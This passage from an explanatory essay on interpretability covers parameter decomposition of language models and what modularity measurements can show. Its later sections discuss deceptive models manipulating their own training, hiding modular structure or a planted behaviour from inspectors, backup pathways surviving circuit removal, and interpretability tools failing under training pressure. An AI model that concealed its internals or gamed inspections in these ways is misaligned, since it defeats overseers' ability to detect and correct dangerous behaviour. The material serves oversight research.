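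This version recovered the expected components more accurately and worked on a network with three MLP layers. But the two methods gave different results for the weights leading out of the neurons in the 50-neuron network. The first had split them into about 100 components, one for each function, while the second found a single component made of 50 pieces that always worked together. Bushnaq and colleagues think a poorly chosen setting made the first result wrong. They had not been sure of the correct answer beforehand, even though they had designed the toy network, so parameter decomposition still has the problem of competing explanations.

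*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the stochastic method to a two-layer transformer and to GPT-2 small, but used only two sentences for GPT-2, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. The paper warns that when a decomposition covers so little of a model's behaviour, training can add new computations to the unused pieces. The result might be a neat circuit that the original model doesn't contain.

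### From toy networks to language models

Random ablations can also miss the most damaging combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore added an adversary that searches for the way of shrinking supposedly unimportant pieces that most changes the model's output. If two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions, removing both has no effect but removing only one does, so a method that only removed them together would wrongly treat them as unimportant.

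Testing many combinations, whether random or chosen by the adversary, also guards against memorisation. If the method always removed all the unimportant pieces together, a decomposition could have one piece for each training example, with all the others marked unimportant for that example. It would reproduce every output without showing how the model works.

The researchers applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. The number used hardly changed when they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many pieces available. Transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but approximate an MLP's computation, used nearly every available feature, whether the dictionary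 was small or large.

The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

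The 205 pieces therefore leave out much of what the model has learned. Other methods lose a lot too. Earlier work on GPT-4 reported a figure of 10% after replacing just one layer with a sparse autoencoder, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

The pieces are also less independent than the method is meant to make them. The adversary moved the model's predictions moderately far from the original after 20 search steps (a divergence of 0.83), and the divergence reached 40 after 320 steps. So some combinations of "unimportant" pieces must matter a great deal. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough. They don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit tiny random effects that would almost never matter in practice.

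Many pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it". The decomposition also found a pair of pieces, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, that directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. An analyst would normally have treated a single head in the second layer as the unit responsible, because it attended mainly to the previous token. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query pieces had little effect.

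Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended parameter decomposition to larger models. They paired each piece of a weight matrix with a feature in the model's activations, and trained the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the model's final output. To test whether the pieces had coherent meanings, they gave an AI judge four examples of text that activated a piece and one that belonged to a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out, which guessing would do 20% of the time.

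| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based method | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Adversarial method | 37% | 20% | 22% |

In these tests, the adversarial method was no better or barely better than guessing on the two larger models, though its developers might have got more out of it. Cao and colleagues' pieces were also easier to edit. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces associated with a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces.

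However, they decomposed only one matrix in each of these models. The largest model they decomposed more fully was GPT-2 small, whose 72 attention and MLP matrices they split into 442,368 pieces. In that model, they recovered much of a known circuit that predicts which of two people a sentence should mention next. Some pieces were still too broad. For example, one responded to the token after any name, though a more specific signal seemed to be needed.

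Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that any combination of pieces be removable, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. That requirement is supposed to stop features from splitting and let analysts combine explanations of different inputs. They may therefore have scaled the method to larger models partly by giving up one of parameter decomposition's main advantages.

### What becomes of modules

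Parameter decomposition keeps the functional part of Filan's hope but drops the structural part. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and write that otherwise it could not be divided into separate functional units. But their method does not require those units to be weakly connected to each other or to occupy different neurons. Its success would support the idea that networks have parts, but would not make a low n-cut more informative.

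The pieces are also much smaller than the modules Filan had in mind. The 2026 study includes a method for grouping pieces that are important at the same token into larger components. The researchers rarely used it, because the individual pieces were already fairly easy to interpret, and they did not tune it carefully. The method also can't connect pieces that do related work at different tokens, as the query and key weights of an induction head may.

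Analysts would still have to understand how the pieces interact. Ten thousand pieces form about 50 million pairs, and even the 205 that matter at a typical token form 20,910. The researchers traced a few behaviours by hand, including how the model closes brackets, and changed its predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece. They have not yet explained how pieces combine inside the MLPs' activation functions. A preliminary analysis suggests these interactions may be simpler than the worst case, which would make a big difference to the work needed to understand a larger model.

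## When modular structure is avoided or disguised

When a network's rescaled weights form false clusters, they mislead researchers by accident. Such errors are more likely when someone, or the model itself, benefits from a particular result, so the same measurement then supports a weaker conclusion.

### Three sources of pressure

Developers can cause this problem unintentionally by training on a modularity score, which rewards anything that improves the score, whether or not it helps people understand the network. This has already happened in mild forms. The clusterability loss improved GPT-2 small's score without clear evidence that the clusters specialised. Similarly, SoLU, a replacement for the usual activation function, greatly increased the share of MLP neurons with a recognisable meaning, but its designers found some evidence that it did so partly by hiding other features.

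Pressure to avoid or disguise modular structure can also come from people who want a model to resist inspection. Suppose a law let companies release large models only if inspectors could find and explain their modules. A company whose model failed might look for the easiest way to pass, and a saboteur who had planted a hidden behaviour would want inspectors to miss it. Unlike a well-meaning developer, neither would be glad to learn that a score no longer reflected how well people understood the model.

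The third source is a capable model that influences its own training. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Evan Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it behaves well in training because it understands the training process and is trying to manipulate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that are hard to analyze.

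Hubinger treats gradient descent and a deceptive model as separate adversaries, and guesses that gradient descent is easier to deal with because it works in small, simple steps that researchers might learn to follow, while a deceptive model could plan. He also gives reasons why gradient descent might be harder. It can change any weight directly, and training uses far more computation than running the finished model. Nobody could settle this by experiment when he wrote in 2022, and his case still rests on argument.

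The source of the pressure to avoid or disguise modular structure affects which measurements an overseer can still trust. Gradient descent optimizes only the loss, so a measure that developers leave out of it should stay mostly reliable. But a person or model that knows how inspectors work could target every measure they use.

### What finding a module proves

Differently connected circuits can do the same job, even when nobody has tried to disguise them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They used four sets of tokens, from rare to common, and a mixture. For each, they searched for a circuit three times in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

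The 75 circuits differed in their connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger, as if the models copied rare and common tokens in different ways. But even repeated searches with the same set of tokens gave different circuits, and circuits found with one set generally worked on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

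An overseer who finds one of these circuits knows that it can do the copying by itself, but not whether the model also copies elsewhere, so deleting it might leave another route intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the hypothetical example of a report that describes a deceptive circuit as completely removed, even though a backup pathway has emerged since the removal.

A module may also work only on the inputs that researchers tried. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with different variants of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples, although the circuits for copying did work on each other's examples. Comparing the circuits' connections would not have revealed this difference, so overseers need to test each circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it.

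The test also has to exclude the rest of the network, because a module can look self-sufficient when other parts contribute to the result. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only the connections their search had selected, the circuit's apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points.

### What failing to find one proves

An overseer can miss a function by looking for the wrong kind of part. In the tanh network that Saha and colleagues studied, an overseer who looked only for groups of neurons would have reported no modules, even though the network's tasks were partly separable.

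A lack of tidy structure is also not a sign that someone is hiding something. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so researchers can draw every neuron's activity as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolution, and its parts corresponded fairly well to separate features of the picture. The other, which learned the finished picture by gradient descent, split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed them with unrelated concepts.

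A search can also miss a circuit because it covers only part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of researchers who examine 30% of a model's computations and find no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70%. It recommends that they state exactly where they looked instead of reporting that no such circuit exists.

Pressure makes even a thorough search less informative. Suppose that 10% of systems of some kind contain a dangerous module, and that an inspection detects it with probability *d*. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance that the module is there is

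0.1 × (1 − *d*) / [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9]

Without pressure, the module might be equally likely to be anywhere in the network, so *d* would equal the share that the inspection covers. The last column assumes that concealment lowers *d* to 5% regardless of coverage.

| Share of network inspected | Remaining risk without concealment | Remaining risk with concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
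| 90% | 1.1% | 9.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why an overseer can't treat coverage as the probability of detection. Finding a dangerous module should remain stronger evidence of danger than finding none is of safety, because few people would gain from making a safe system look dangerous.

### "OK", "dangerous" and "don't know"

When asked whether his approach could in principle catch every unsafe system, Filan imagined a set of tools that would together label a system "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know". He said the question was how often they would have to use "don't know".

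The right threshold for "OK" depends on what mistakes cost. Let *L* be the loss from releasing a dangerous system and *D* the loss from holding back a safe one. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, release is worthwhile only when

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *L*)

If releasing a dangerous system is 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one, release is justified only if *p* is below about 0.1%. If the initial risk is 10%, an inspection would have to detect more than 99% of dangerous modules for a clean result to justify release. Every inspection in the table should therefore end in "don't know". Filan was concerned with human extinction, for which the ratio would be far higher.

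A tool that nearly always gave inconclusive results would block many useful systems, and developers under competitive pressure might start to ignore it. Filan assumes that developers would hold back a system that failed a check, but it is harder to assume they would hold one back after an inconclusive result.

When the danger is catastrophic, false reassurance is still worse than an inconclusive result, because it removes the reason to keep looking. An overseer who gets an inconclusive result can try another tool, restrict what the system is allowed to do, or train a different system.

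Hubinger also points out that some tools may work only on models that are not trying to evade them. Such a tool cannot establish that a model meets this condition, so its "OK" would be weak evidence by itself. He suggests checking for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and training the model so that it never develops that property. This helps only if deception does require it. Hubinger notes that a short planning horizon might not prevent deception, because a model could cooperate with later versions of itself.

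### Safeguards and the evidence for them

An n-cut is computed from the weights alone, without running the model, so the model cannot change its behaviour in response to being inspected. But this does not protect against any pressure during training to avoid or disguise modular structure, because that pressure would already have affected the weights.

Looking inside a model can reveal what behavioural tests miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests did not reveal but other researchers detected from the models' activations. However, hiding a behaviour from tests is different from hiding structure from someone who examines activations.

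Hiding its modular structure might also make a network work less well. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analysed two-layer networks without activation functions. It proved that many different internal representations can produce the same outputs, and constructed one in which the hidden activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant. Such arrangements were compatible with good performance on new data and with resistance to noisy inputs, but not with resistance to small random changes in the weights, which required the similarities between internal representations to reflect the task. Simulations of non-linear networks gave consistent results.

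An arbitrary internal arrangement may therefore make a network more fragile. But the theorem only restricts how similar two inputs look inside the network. It doesn't restrict which neurons carry the information, so it doesn't guarantee modules made of neurons. Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured representations could harm generalisation, creativity and later learning in large models. Their evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures, and both skull networks produced the same output. The idea that concealment would noticeably handicap a capable model is still conjecture.

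Requiring several measures to agree should make a network harder to disguise. Béna and Goodman considered each of their three measures of specialisation unsatisfactory alone, but took some confidence from the measures' broad agreement. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that tests explanations against many criteria. Neither group tested whether such agreement holds when someone tries to satisfy all the measures at once.

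The benefit depends on how independent the measures are. Suppose three measures each miss 20% of dangerous systems. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss only 0.8%. If half of each measure's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss just over 10%. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. Three measures that all group neurons could therefore share a serious blind spot. Measures that differ more may disagree even without any pressure, as Lange and colleagues' upstream and downstream groupings did. Requiring them to agree would then produce more "don't know" answers.

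Ablation has better support because it tests a claim about a module by changing the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a token from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the researchers' circuit search and transfer tests then detected the difference. This makes their failure to find such a difference in the copying task more credible.

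Ablation is better at showing that a module matters than at showing that nothing else can do its job. Béna and Goodman note that studies of the brain have found that damaging one area at a time can lead to wrong conclusions about causes, even when the results form a double dissociation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a stricter standard for claims about a whole network, under which researchers would have to justify every component they leave out of an explanation.

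Developers could also keep some measures out of training, so that training doesn't directly reward exploiting them. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, however, Olah sees an advantage in including them, because good interpretability tools would let developers give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself.

That feedback is useful only if the tools keep working when developers train on their results. Hubinger gives the example of a tool showing that a model cares about gold coins. If developers penalise that result, the model may stop caring about gold coins, or it may still care while the tool no longer shows it. In 2022 he said there had been essentially no progress on tools that could withstand such training. He proposed starting with small experiments that train a model on an interpretability measure and then examine how the measure fails.

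Developers could use some measures in training and reserve others for a final check. The reasoning is sound for gradient descent, but how well this approach would work against a capable model is conjecture. Hubinger expects it to be very hard to keep a large language model from learning that interpretability tools exist.

A reserved measure can also lose its value through repeated use. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing the final check, and developers train a new model whenever one fails. If every attempt produces a dangerous model with the same independent chance, the probability that one passes within 20 attempts is

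1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developers selected for models that passed the measure, even though the loss never included it. To keep the check informative, they would have to limit the number of attempts and count earlier failures as evidence against the model that finally passes.
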